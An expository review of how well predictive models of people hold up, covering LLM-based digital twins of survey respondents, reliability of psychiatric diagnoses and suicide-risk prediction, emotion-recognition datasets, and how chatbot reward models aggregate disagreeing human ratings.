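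Most of the shortfall seems to come from the 500 answers rather than from GPT-4.1, because the answers contain little about how someone will respond to these particular questions. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and several other models, and the highest correlation from any setup was 0.232. Twins based on Centaur did worse than those based on GPT. The researchers then gave the same 500 answers to a conventional method based on decision trees, and trained it on real people's responses to each new question. Even with 650 people to learn from, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The Fragile Families teams had run into much the same limit with 12,942 variables.

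The twins also look better in this comparison than 0.2 suggests. They had seen no responses to the new questions, but they ranked people as well as the conventional method did after training on about 180 responses.

Twins do much better when the new questions are close to the old ones. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) built twins of 500 members of a long-running German household panel and tested them on 183 held-back questions from the same survey. The best correlation across people was 0.59. Answers about someone's job, family and household often imply one another, which probably explains much of the difference from Peng and colleagues' result. No single figure describes how good twins are, because the correlation depends on how close the questions are to what the prompt already contains.

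### Right totals, wrong people

The same kind of model can forecast experiments well but individuals badly. Suppose 60 out of 100 people support a new tax and 40 oppose it, and three simulations each predict their answers.

| Simulation | Predicted support | People it gets right | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Names 60 supporters at random** | 60% | 52% | 0 |
| **Answers "support" for everyone** | 100% | 60% | undefined |
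| **Names 60 supporters, 48 of them correctly** | 60% | 76% | 0.5 |

The first simulation matches the poll result exactly but uses no information about individuals. On average, it correctly identifies 36 of the 60 supporters (60%) and 16 of the 40 opponents (40%). The second gets more individuals right, but its poll result is useless. If an advertisement then raised real support from 60% to 66%, a simulation could predict the six-point rise without identifying anyone who had changed their mind.

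The way researchers calculate a correlation can hide the same problem. If nearly everyone agrees that they are kind to others and disagrees that they enjoy arguments, a model that predicts those two answers for everyone will produce predictions that correlate well with each person's answers across the questions, even though it can't tell people apart. Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues' 2024 correlations ran across questions, while their own ran across people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports both kinds of correlation for twins built from Toubia and colleagues' dataset. The correlations across questions were medium to large, while most of those across people were below 0.30.

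### Five distortions and a reply

Peng and colleagues list five ways their twins misrepresented people. The first is **insufficient individuation**. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers of a model given no personal information than to those of the people they represented. The second is **stereotyping**, because the twins' answers were closer still to those of a simulation given only demographic facts.

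We should partly expect these two findings from any weak predictor. If a prediction has a correlation of 0.2 with people's answers, its squared error is smallest when it varies only a fifth as much as they do. Making the twins vary more, without giving them better information, would make the sample look more realistic but the individual predictions worse. Two cautious guesses about someone will also tend to be closer to each other than to her actual answer, because her answer contains chance variation that neither guess could include. The missing variety is still a serious fault for a researcher who needs a realistic population.

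The twins showed **representation bias**, meaning they were more accurate for some groups, including people with more education and income and those with moderate political views. Some of this difference could arise because some groups answer less consistently than others. In Park and colleagues' data, the consistency of people's own answers over two weeks also differed by education and income, and the accuracy gaps for their best simulation were no larger than those differences.

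The twins also had **ideological biases**. They were more likely than their originals to answer that people are fair and can be trusted, and their answers were more accepting of algorithms that select job applicants. The last distortion is **hyper-rationality**. Twins tended to give correct answers to factual questions that people got wrong. They showed a strong default effect, a tendency to keep the preselected option, in a famous experiment but not in a newly designed one. This suggests that the model was reproducing published accounts of the famous result from its training data rather than simulating the behaviour.

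Park and colleagues' 2026 revision tested for the same distortions. Simulations based on demographic facts again agreed more often with a generic model's answers (75%) than with the participant's (61%). When the prompt included the interview and survey answers, the simulations agreed more often with the participant's answers (73%) than with the generic ones (64%), and the spread of answers rose from 70% to 87% of the real spread. Across eight measures of distortion, the richer prompts closed a median of 54% of the gap to real people, but they did not reduce hyper-rationality in the economic games.

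So insufficient individuation isn't inherent in the method. But the revision tested twins on the General Social Survey, with other answers from that survey in the prompt, rather than on studies like Peng and colleagues' 19 new ones. We don't yet know whether Claude Opus 5.5 would do much better than 0.2 on those studies.

### Small changes of wording

Dillion and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) suspected that this was because the scenarios resembled text in the training data. They argue that language models generalise to similar wording, even when the meanings differ. To test this, they took 30 of the scenarios and changed a few words, or even one letter, so that the meaning changed a lot. Negative ratings mean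 immoral and positive ratings mean moral.

| What Person X did | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| **Cut off an elder's beard to shame him** | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| **Cut off an elder's beard to shave him** | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| **Shut the elevator on an elderly neighbor** | −2.36 | −3.47 |
| **Shut the elevator on an elderly mosquito** | 1.22 | −3.28 |
| **Copied a classmate's exam answers** | −2.24 | −3.80 |
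| **Copied a classmate's notes about the exam** | −1.27 | −2.37 |

GPT-4o-mini rated the barber and the enemy of mosquitoes almost as harshly as the original offenders. Schröder and colleagues also report notable discrepancies for Centaur, and found that models differed widely in their ratings of the new scenarios. They conclude that researchers must check a model against human answers in every new application.

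The result is a reason for caution about unusual questions, but it doesn't show how often models fail on ordinary ones, because the researchers wrote the changes to expose this weakness. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025. It also responded to some of the changes, and its rating for copying shifted more than people's did. People were less sure about the new scenarios, and their ratings varied more for the shaved elder than for the shamed one, perhaps because some of them misread the word too.

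There is also evidence that GPT-4 responds to small changes in wording. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects in survey experiments. The two versions of a message in such an experiment may differ by only a few words. If GPT-4 usually ignored these differences, it would usually have predicted no effect and could not have reached that correlation.

### Where people agree and models do not

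Newer and larger models have improved, but they remain well short of people. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 language models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, the same tasks that people had done in 258 experiments on common sense. Many of the tasks have no correct answer, such as judging how much blame each of several people deserves for a bad outcome, or what a speaker meant by an ambiguous sentence.

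The researchers compared the average human answer to each question with the model's average over ten runs. They also estimated how well one group of people would predict another.

| Experiments using | Best model's $R^2$ | Another group of people |
|---|---|---|
| **Text** | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| **Images** | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| **Video** | 0.43 | 0.92 |

$R^2$ here is the squared correlation, so 0.59 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77. The right-hand column shows that people's average judgments are very stable even where no one could mark them right or wrong. To check that the models' lower scores weren't caused by old or badly converted experiments, Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants. The new participants' average answers matched the original averages with an $R^2$ of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

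The 11 experiments whose papers reported accuracy provide no evidence that the models differ from people because they reason better. People were right 79% of the time and Gemini 73%, a difference that could be due to chance, and Gemini resembled people more in the experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. The sample is small, though, and Wu and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that people do well, so this result doesn't contradict the hyper-rationality that Peng and colleagues found on tasks that people do badly.

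The results partly support the claim that training fails without checkable answers. Over the same two years, models improved much faster on mathematics, science and programming tests than at matching human judgments. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because computers can generate and check endless mathematics and programming problems but can't automatically check a judgment about blame. Still, among models with public weights, larger ones matched people better on text, so models do learn something about such judgments. Release date made no clear difference once size was taken into account. This fits Binz and colleagues' finding that training a model to be a better assistant makes it a slightly worse model of people.

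### Whether traits hang together in the right way

Psychologists judge a questionnaire partly by how its scores relate to other measures. Anxiety scores, for instance, should rise with neuroticism and be only weakly related to vocabulary. A simulation could reproduce every average correctly and still distort these relations, which would make it useless for testing theories about them.

Simulations tend to make people too coherent. In Park and colleagues' survey data, the average correlation between participants' attitudes and their political ideology was 0.26. It was 0.57 in simulations based on demographic facts and 0.38 in those based on interviews and survey answers. A political scientist who studied only the simulated Americans would conclude that the country was much more polarised than it is.

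Zhang and Ma found the same tendency in personality tests. They checked whether each item was as strongly connected to its trait among twins as among people, a property called metric invariance. If "is talkative" is a better sign of extraversion in one group than in the other, the two groups' scores don't mean quite the same thing. None of their comparisons between people and twins showed metric invariance. More than half of the items differed significantly, often because the connection was stronger among the twins. But richer information brought the relations between traits closer to the human ones, as did a statistical correction based on real answers from a quarter or half of the participants.

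They also tested six models on 16 classic experiments about biases in judgment and compared the results with the effects that Toubia and colleagues had measured in their participants. Five models reproduced five to seven of the effects, and the sixth reproduced 11. In one experiment, people see a high or low number before estimating how many countries there are in Africa, and the number pulls their estimates towards it. One model answered 54, the correct figure, for 99.95% of its twins. In another experiment, roughly 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk of its own, but fewer than 10% of twins refused it in the five models with reported rates.

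A model can predict people's average answers to personality questions even when the construct behind the questions is very doubtful. In August 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli scientists* described a study in the journal *iScience* by Rotem Monsa, Aviv Zohar and Shahar Arzy of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The researchers had GPT-4 write one personality questionnaire from the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual and another from an astrology textbook, which assigns traits to star signs. Participants rated how much they agreed with statements such as "finds it easy to trust people". The team reported that GPT-4 accurately predicted the population's answers before 600 people filled in the questionnaires.

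The items were new, so the model could not have looked up the results. Monsa suggests that language models learn the structure of personality from the way people write about one another, which would explain why the source of the items has so little effect on the forecast. A sentence written to describe a Scorpio still describes traits such as jealousy or ambition, so a model can estimate how many people will say it fits them, even if date of birth has no effect on character.

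## Clinical validation: psychiatric diagnoses, treatment response and suicide risk

No blood test or brain scan can confirm that someone has depression. A model that learns to diagnose it must therefore learn from clinicians' opinions or from what patients report about themselves. A construct that corresponds to nothing real can do more harm in psychiatry than in a star-sign questionnaire, because psychiatric diagnoses affect who gets treatment and which patients researchers test each drug on.

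### Two clinicians and one patient

Before publishing the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-5, in 2013, the American Psychiatric Association tested how well clinicians agreed on its diagnoses. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (2013) describes the design. At 11 academic centres, 279 clinicians interviewed 2,246 patients, over 86% of whom had a second interview with a different clinician between four hours and two weeks later. The clinicians didn't know what anyone else had diagnosed. They interviewed patients in their usual way, then filled in a computer checklist of symptoms.

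*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) gives the results, including these for adults.

| Diagnosis | Kappa between two clinicians | Lowest and highest site |
|---|---|---|
| **Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia)** | 0.78 | 0.75, 0.80 |
| **Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)** | 0.67 | 0.63, 0.69 |
| **Bipolar I disorder** | 0.56 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| **Schizophrenia** | 0.46 | 0.39, 0.50 |
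| **Major depressive disorder** | 0.28 | 0.13, 0.42 |
| **Generalised anxiety disorder** | 0.20 | one site only |

To see what these numbers mean for a patient, suppose that clinicians give a diagnosis to a share $P$ of patients. If one clinician has made the diagnosis, the chance that a second one will make it too is

$$P + \kappa(1-P)$$

At the Houston site, clinicians diagnosed depression in 36% of patients, with a kappa of 0.25. So when one clinician diagnosed depression, the other did too 52% of the time (0.36 + 0.25 × 0.64). For PTSD at the same site, the figure was 82%.

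The researchers' main explanation is that many patients have several problems at once. A veteran might have nightmares, feel low, worry constantly and drink heavily. One clinician might diagnose PTSD, depression, anxiety and an alcohol disorder, while another might decide that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms. The two would then disagree about three of the four diagnoses. Only a minority of the Houston patients had just one of these four conditions.

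Psychiatric News' *What We Learned From DSM-5 Field Trials* defends the low figures on similar grounds. The criteria for depression had hardly changed since the previous edition, but the trials for that edition had screened patients carefully and given clinicians special training. The new trials accepted patients without such screening.

Agreement can be much higher when interviewers follow a script. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, 60 people completed the same structured interview twice, and kappa was 0.77 for depression and 0.71 for generalised anxiety. These results are only loosely comparable with those of the field trials, because the diagnoses were lifetime ones and the sample was small and drawn from a different group. Both interviews will also share any error in the script, such as leaving out a question about something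 important in depression.

### What one label can cover

A reliable diagnosis can still cover several illnesses, and the researchers who ran the field trials give fever as an example. A diagnosis of depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, and at least one of them must be low mood or loss of interest. There are 227 combinations of symptoms that meet this rule. A single symptom can also include opposites, such as sleeping too little or too much.

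*Part II* partly attributes the low reliability of depression to this variety among patients. But variety can't be the whole explanation, because PTSD allows far more of it. The published criteria require at least one of five symptoms of reliving the event, one of two forms of avoidance, two of seven changes in thinking and mood, and two of six signs of being on edge. The number of qualifying combinations is

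$$31 \times 3 \times 120 \times 57 = 636{,}120$$

and yet clinicians agreed about PTSD much more often than about depression. PTSD also requires a traumatic event, which may give clinicians something definite to look for.

Low reliability and mixed groups of patients cause different problems for a model. Low reliability mainly lowers its measured score, as in Richie and colleagues' simulations. Even if a model learned perfectly how clinicians in general would diagnose each patient, its predictions would correlate at only $\sqrt{\kappa}$ with a single clinician's diagnoses, which is 0.53 for depression and 0.82 for PTSD.

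More labels of the same kind wouldn't help if one diagnosis covers several illnesses. Suppose that "depression" covers four equally common illnesses, and that a brain scan detects one of them perfectly and the other three not at all. In a study with equal numbers of patients and healthy people, a model using the scan would correctly classify every healthy person but only a quarter of the patients, for an accuracy of 62.5%. The researchers would conclude that the scan was nearly useless for depression, and they would miss that it detected one illness perfectly because all the patients had the same label.

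### Looking for depression in the brain

The most thorough search for a brain-based test for depression is *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning–Based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder* (2024), by Winter, Blanke and colleagues. They trained and tested 4 million models on data from 856 people with current or past depression and 945 healthy people. The data included scans of the brain's structure, activity and wiring, and a score for genetic risk. Average accuracy ranged from 48.1% to 62.0%, when calling everyone healthy would have scored 52.5%.

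Combining the types of scan didn't help, and neither did analysing people separately by age, sex, treatment or whether they had recovered. The results for brain structure were similar in a second group of 1,198 people. Accuracy didn't improve significantly when Winter and colleagues simulated perfectly reliable measurements, which counts against unreliability as the main cause of the low accuracy. The task was also easier than clinical diagnosis, which often requires telling depression from anxiety or PTSD and rarely involves telling depressed patients from healthy volunteers.

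Low accuracy could come from a mixture of illnesses like the one in the example, or from a single illness that leaves only faint traces on a scan, so it doesn't tell us whether depression is several illnesses. Winter and colleagues' analysis of the models' mistakes suggests that dividing patients into subgroups by severity might be useful.

Real brain differences between groups can be of little use for diagnosing individuals. The Brain & Behavior Research Foundation's *Large Machine-Learning Study Searches for Diagnostic Biomarkers in Major Depressive Disorder* (2023) describes another large study that found no single marker that could identify depression across its varied patients. The study did find that the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, tended to have unusually strong connections to other areas in people with depression. Even if patients average half a standard deviation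 above healthy people on some measure, a respectable difference in psychology, the best cut-off classifies only 60% of people correctly.

Weak signals also require large samples. A study needs about 85 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, but about 3,100 for a correlation of 0.05. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues reported in 2022 that researchers need thousands of participants to find reproducible links between brain scans and behaviour.

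Many biomarker studies are far smaller. *Machine learning for immune biomarkers in severe mental illness*, a 2026 review, covers 43 studies that used immune markers, averaging about 270 participants. The diagnostic models had ROC AUCs from 0.65 to 0.99. Small studies can produce high scores by luck. A model with a true accuracy of 60% has about a one in ten chance of scoring 70% or more when tested on 50 people. The chance is higher if researchers try several models and report the best one.

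### Schizophrenia treatment, from one trial to the next

Psychiatrists might accept an imperfect diagnosis if a model could predict which patients will improve. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could predict which patients with schizophrenia would meet the criteria for remission after four weeks in five international trials of antipsychotic drugs. The data covered 1,513 patients and included 217 variables recorded at the start, such as symptoms, blood tests and whether the patient got a drug or a placebo.

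Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on patients in remission and its accuracy on the other patients. Guessing scores 0.50.

| Patients used for the test | Average balanced accuracy | Results above chance |
|---|---|---|
| **The same patients the model learned from** | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| **Held-out patients from the same trial** | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| **Patients from a different trial** | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
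| **A fifth trial, after training on the other four** | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

Overfitting explains most of the fall. Accuracy drops by 12 points between the first two rows, where only the patients change, and by another six when the trial changes too. The 0.60 is probably slightly too high as well, because Chekroud and colleagues tried 400 settings of the method and picked the best using the same held-out patients. So these models never worked well on new patients even within a trial, and had little accuracy to lose in the next one.

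**Differences between patients** could explain some of the remaining drop. One trial enrolled teenagers, another older adults, and a third people in their first episode of illness. But the models transferred badly even between the most similar trials. Results were slightly above chance for a few pairs of adult trials, but this didn't hold consistently when the researchers changed the definition of improvement.

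**The outcome** also rests on judgement, because all five trials measured response on the same symptom scale, on which a clinician rates the patient. It depends on the cut-off researchers choose, too. Among the same 1,513 patients, 54% met a standard of a 25% reduction in symptoms, 34% met the remission criteria, and 20% met a standard of a 50% reduction. However, Chekroud and colleagues found the same pattern of failure with all of these definitions, so the choice of cut-off doesn't explain it. They didn't test whether the scale itself misses something important.

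They also mention missing information, such as social circumstances, and subtle differences in how trials recruit and treat patients. A model trained on one trial can't learn the effect of anything that was the same for everyone in it. All five trials came from one drug company and had much in common, so ordinary clinics are likely to differ from each other more than these trials did.

Other models have done better in new settings. *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* (Burghoorn, Booij et al., 2024) reviews 28 studies that tested models of treatment outcome on new groups of patients with mood, anxiety or psychotic disorders. The average ROC AUC was 0.72, a fair result, but Burghoorn and colleagues estimate that a similar model in another setting could score anywhere from 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.89. They also used the best-performing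 model when a study reported several, and rated only two studies as being of low concern for both methods and applicability. A hospital therefore can't rely on a published average and would have to test a model on its own patients.

### Suicide and the problem of rare events

Suicide is a recorded outcome, so it seems to avoid the difficulties of diagnosis and symptom scales. It is hard to predict mainly because it is rare.

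Take 10,000 people who have just left hospital after treatment for self-harm. About 2%, or 200 people, will die by suicide within a year. Suppose a model correctly flags 45% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of everyone else (its specificity). It flags 90 of the 200 people who will die and misses 110. It also flags 5% of the other 9,800, which is 490 people. Of its 580 alarms, only 90 are true, or about 16%. In general,

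$$\text{share of alarms that are true} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1-\text{specificity})(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of people to whom the event happens. The same model gives very different results in different groups.

| Group and event within a year | How common it is | True alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **General population, suicide** | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| **After a stay in a psychiatric hospital, suicide** | 0.5% | 4.3% |
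| **After hospital treatment for self-harm, suicide** | 2% | 15.5% |
| **After hospital treatment for self-harm, more self-harm** | 16% | 63% |

The base rates, sensitivity and specificity come from *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 53 studies with 35 million records. In studies that followed a whole group of people over time, the average ROC AUC was 0.69 for models of suicide and 0.80 for models of self-harm. The models had classified more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide as low risk. Overall, the models were no better than the older questionnaires that many clinical guidelines advise against using.

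Some studies had looked much more promising because they selected a group of people who had harmed themselves and a comparison group who hadn't, often in equal numbers. With groups of equal size, 90% of the alarms from the model in the example would be true. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to have a low risk of bias.

Even here the labels sometimes need interpretation. Most studies identify self-harm from codes in hospital records, and a code for an injury doesn't always show what the patient intended. In one study, more than a third of the 5,167 patients had a code for self-injury but hadn't attempted suicide. Some had overdosed by accident.

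Spittal and colleagues conclude that these models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and that everyone treated in hospital for self-harm should have their needs assessed and receive proper aftercare. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more hopeful. They reviewed 167 models, only 8% of which had been tested on new data, and identified five that performed well in such tests. They report the argument that mental health services have to ration treatment somehow and, without a model, rely on clinicians' judgement alone.

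The two reviews agree on much of the evidence, and their dispute is partly about how an alarm should be used. In the example, people with an alarm are about 13 times as likely to die by suicide as people without one (15.5% against 1.2%). That difference could justify a phone call and an early appointment, which do little harm to the 490 people who didn't need them. It wouldn't justify locking people up, or turning away the 9,420 without an alarm, among whom most of the deaths occur. Neither review compares the models with unaided clinicians, the comparison Meehl would have asked for.

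### Predicting symptoms instead of diagnoses

Researchers can avoid relying on a disputed diagnosis by predicting something more specific. In *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025) responded to the failures across trials by predicting the current severity of people's depressive symptoms. They used the same type of algorithm as Chekroud and colleagues and trained it on 366 hospital patients in Münster. The final model used only five facts about each person: general functioning, extraversion, neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions), physical complaints and emotional abuse in childhood.

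In nine other groups of people, the correlation between predicted and reported severity averaged 0.60, ranging from 0.48 in a sample from the general population to 0.73 among hospital patients. A model can evidently work across hospitals, regions and types of treatment. But this was easier than predicting who will get better. Questions about neuroticism and depression both ask how often people feel bad, so the model was partly predicting one set of complaints from another.

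*Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research* gives a similar example, in which models predicting depression made errors only 3% to 4% larger when researchers tested them on people from a different region instead of on a random selection of people. The choice of algorithm made even less difference.

Language models can now process a whole clinical interview, but they still need labels that are treated as correct. *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias*, by Tay, Woo and colleagues, describes a model trained on the Facebook posts of more than 60,000 people, using their descriptions of their own personalities as the ground truth. The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus, a set of recorded interviews often used to test models for detecting depression, takes its labels from an eight-question form that the participants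 filled in. A model that does well on this corpus has learned to predict answers to the form, which isn't the same as learning to diagnose depression.

A model's score can depend heavily on which diagnoses it is scored against. If those diagnoses were as reliable as the ones from the scripted interview, the limit for depression would rise from 0.53 to 0.88. A developer could therefore report much better results by switching to scripted interviews, without improving the model.

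### Learning new groups from data

A more ambitious response is to look for better diagnoses to replace the existing ones. As early as 1920, Emil Kraepelin, the German psychiatrist who had separated schizophrenia from mood disorders in the 1890s, wrote that the evidence didn't support a strict separation. The National Institute of Mental Health, the main American funder of this research, runs the Research Domain Criteria programme, in which scientists look for measures of symptoms and biology that vary together, regardless of diagnosis. In the DSM-5 field trials, patients also rated themselves on 13 kinds of symptom that occur across diagnoses.

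Clustering algorithms can search for new groups without diagnostic labels, by putting people with similar symptoms, scans or test results together. But many of these algorithms will produce groups whether or not any exist. Suppose that depression is a single scale of severity and that patients' scores form one bell curve. An algorithm set to find two groups will split the curve in the middle, into "mild" and "severe", with averages 1.6 standard deviations apart. It will find nearly the same split in every new sample, even though the dividing line is arbitrary.

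Finding the same groups again is therefore not enough to show that they are separate illnesses. *Part II* lists the evidence psychiatrists have used for decades to validate diagnoses, including whether patients have a similar course of illness, respond to the same treatment, have relatives with the same disorder and have similar laboratory results. Researchers can also apply these tests to groups found by a computer. For example, they could sort the patients in one set of trials into groups, then check in another set whether one group benefits more from a particular drug than patients of similar severity in the other groups. Researchers could do this without agreeing on what depression is, but they would need an outcome that patients and doctors accept as an improvement.

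## Deployed systems: emotion recognition and chatbots trained on human ratings

Developers train emotion-recognition software and chatbots, both already in wide use, largely on opinions that no later event will confirm, whereas psychiatrists can wait to see whether a patient recovers. Emotion-recognition software learns which feelings people see in a face or a sentence, and chatbots learn, among other things, which answers people like. These judgments are reasonable evidence of what raters think, but problems arise when a customer treats the output as evidence of what someone feels or of what is true.

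### From a face to a label

To build software that recognises emotions in faces, developers need images labelled with emotions. They can ask people to pose an angry or sad face and use the instruction as the label, or they can collect photographs or videos and have raters pick a word for each from a list. They then train a model to predict the label from the image. The software finds a face in each frame of video and gives a probability for every emotion on the list. Software for text works in much the same way, except that raters label comments.

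None of these labels records what the person in the picture felt, and that information would be hard to add. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, found no measurement of the body or brain that reliably identifies an emotion. When people are angry, their blood pressure may rise, fall or stay the same. Studies often find patterns of brain activity that separate anger from fear, but other studies don't find the same patterns. Researchers therefore rely on what participants report, on what observers think, or on their own assumption that, say, a spider causes fear. Barrett and colleagues object to calling a match between such judgements "accuracy", because it shows only that the judgements agree.

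People's own reports are probably the best of these measures, since even Nisbett and Wilson granted that people know their feelings better than onlookers do. Faces are weak evidence of emotion when checked against such measures. Barrett and colleagues cite an analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which the strength of the expected expression correlated with the measure of emotion at an average of 0.32. The expected expression appeared in only 19% of emotional episodes. Among 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, eight gave the smile that psychologists associate with real happiness, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time.

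In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, Barrett puts the rate of scowling during anger at about 25%, and adds that people also scowl when concentrating. Most studies don't report how often an expression appears without the emotion, but the accuracy of emotion recognition software depends on that rate. If an office worker is angry 5% of the time, and scowls in 25% of her angry moments and 5% of the others, only 21% of her scowls occur when she is angry. A program that detected her scowls perfectly and labeled each one as anger would mislabel about four in five of them.

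Posed faces make emotion recognition look easier than it is, because people who pose an emotion come closer to the stereotype than people who feel it. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios, and found that even actors were moderately consistent only in portraying fear, happiness and surprise. *EmoS* (2026), a test of emotional understanding in video, criticises datasets recorded in laboratories as unrealistic, including the interviews used to test models for detecting depression.

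*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) provides the best evidence on the other side. People in North America, Europe and Japan reacted to 2,185 emotional videos, and the researchers could predict the average feeling about each video very accurately from the average facial response. Individuals varied much more, though some of that variation reflected real differences in what they felt. A film studio could use such a system to learn whether a scene frightens audiences, but a manager trying to learn whether one employee is angry would get a much less certain prediction.

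### One comment and five raters

*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset of 58,009 Reddit comments labelled by emotion. Three raters read each comment and chose from 27 emotions or "neutral". If no two of them agreed on any emotion, two more raters labelled the comment. The raters did not see the comment's author, the forum or the earlier conversation. They were 82 native English speakers from India, judging comments from a site whose users are disproportionately young men.

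Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* describes how five raters labeled the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Each gave a different answer: excitement and joy; approval and relief; admiration; gratitude; and approval and desire. The final dataset kept any emotion that at least two raters had chosen, so the comment's official label is approval, which three of the five had not picked.

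At least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of comments, but at least three agreed for only 31%. The rule for adding raters also raises the 94% figure. If raters picked one of the 28 options at random, at least two would match 10% of the time with three raters and 31% of the time with five. The real rate is far above chance, so the labels contain information, but a match between two people out of five is a low standard for treating a label as correct.

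Demszky and colleagues trained a language model on the final labels, and it scored an average F1 of 0.46. It scored 0.64 when they grouped the emotions into six broad ones and 0.69 for broad sentiment, much as the Mars model improved when investigators merged its terrain types. When Kucharski scored the raters against the same consensus labels, the model did better than 87% of them. The model had learned the results of a rule for combining votes, and a consistent model can match those results better than a single voter does, so its higher score doesn't mean it understood the writers better than the raters did. The model also did poorly at first on other emotion datasets and improved only after further training on their labels.

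Newer text models have made modest progress. *Emo Pillars* (2025) reports a score of 0.55 on GoEmotions, and cites a finding that more of the labels fit a comment when readers lack its context. A better model can't recover context it wasn't given. For models that process images and video, recent evidence comes from experiments by Wu and colleagues, which covered common-sense judgements in general, not only emotions. Even the best model was much worse than another group of people at matching the average human judgement, especially on video.

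### What the European Union banned

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In the law's preamble, lawmakers doubted that these systems were reliable, specific or general enough, because expressions vary across cultures and situations, and even within one person. Barrett and colleagues had judged the evidence by the same three standards. Lawmakers also worried that employees and pupils are in a weak position to object to intrusive systems that could lead to unfair treatment.

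The ban covers faces, voices and other biometric data, but Commission guidelines allow companies to infer emotions from written text alone, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026). The scientific reason for the ban does little to justify this exception, since GoEmotions shows that readers of a short text also disagree widely. The exception is easier to defend on privacy grounds, because people have more control over what they write than over their faces.

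The same article covers the November 2026 launch of Thorsten-4, which its maker, the startup millionways, calls a "Large Psychology Model". The model assesses 50 traits from interviews, emails and calls, and the company reports 90% predictive accuracy. That figure means little unless we know what the model predicted, how far ahead, for whom, and how well a trivial rule would have done. If 90% of new employees stay for three months, a program that predicts "stays" for everyone is also 90% accurate. The company says it checked the model against both psychological assessments and later behaviour, but a model could match a questionnaire closely and still predict behaviour poorly.

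### How ratings become a reward

Chatbot developers also collect opinions, but they use them to change what a model does. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to give every answer a score $r$, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a rater will choose:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

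Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 2.2 means 90%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The chatbot then practises on many questions, and further training makes answers with high scores more likely. A penalty, with a strength of $\beta$, stops it from drifting too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the odds of giving answer A instead of B end up as

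$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

This method does not account for the possibility that raters want different things. Suppose 60% of raters prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, and each rater picks their preferred kind 90% of the time.

| Raters | Choose the short answer | Score difference, short minus long |
|---|---|---|
| **Those who like short answers (60%)** | 90% | +2.20 |
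| **Those who like long answers (40%)** | 10% | −2.20 |
| **Everyone together** | 58% | +0.32 |

The reward model learns a slight preference for short answers, although none of the raters has that slight preference. It would learn the same scores if every rater were almost indifferent and chose the short answer 58% of the time, so we can't tell from the scores whether people are divided or just don't care much.

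Training the chatbot then turns this slight preference into a strong one. If it started out giving short and long answers equally often, it would give short ones 58% of the time with $\beta = 1$, and 96% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$, which is closer to what developers use. Users would then favour the kind of answer they get in about 57% of choices, whereas a chatbot that matched each user's taste could reach 90%. If 40% of the recruited raters had preferred short answers and 60% long ones, instead of the reverse, the same procedure would have produced a chatbot that nearly always gives long answers.

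### How much raters disagree, and why

OpenAI reported in 2022 that raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Here too, a model can match a rater more often than raters match one another. A reward model that always picked the more popular answer would match a single rater between 73% and 84% of the time, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the questions.

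The causes of disagreement between raters matter more than its rate, because they call for different remedies. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted disputed comparisons by the reason for the dispute. Some requests were unclear, so raters assumed different purposes. Some raters preferred a different length, format or level of detail. Others disagreed about whether the chatbot should have refused, and some made mistakes. More careful raters would fix only the mistakes. To handle the unclear requests and differences in taste, a chatbot would need to ask users what they mean and adapt to each person's preferences.

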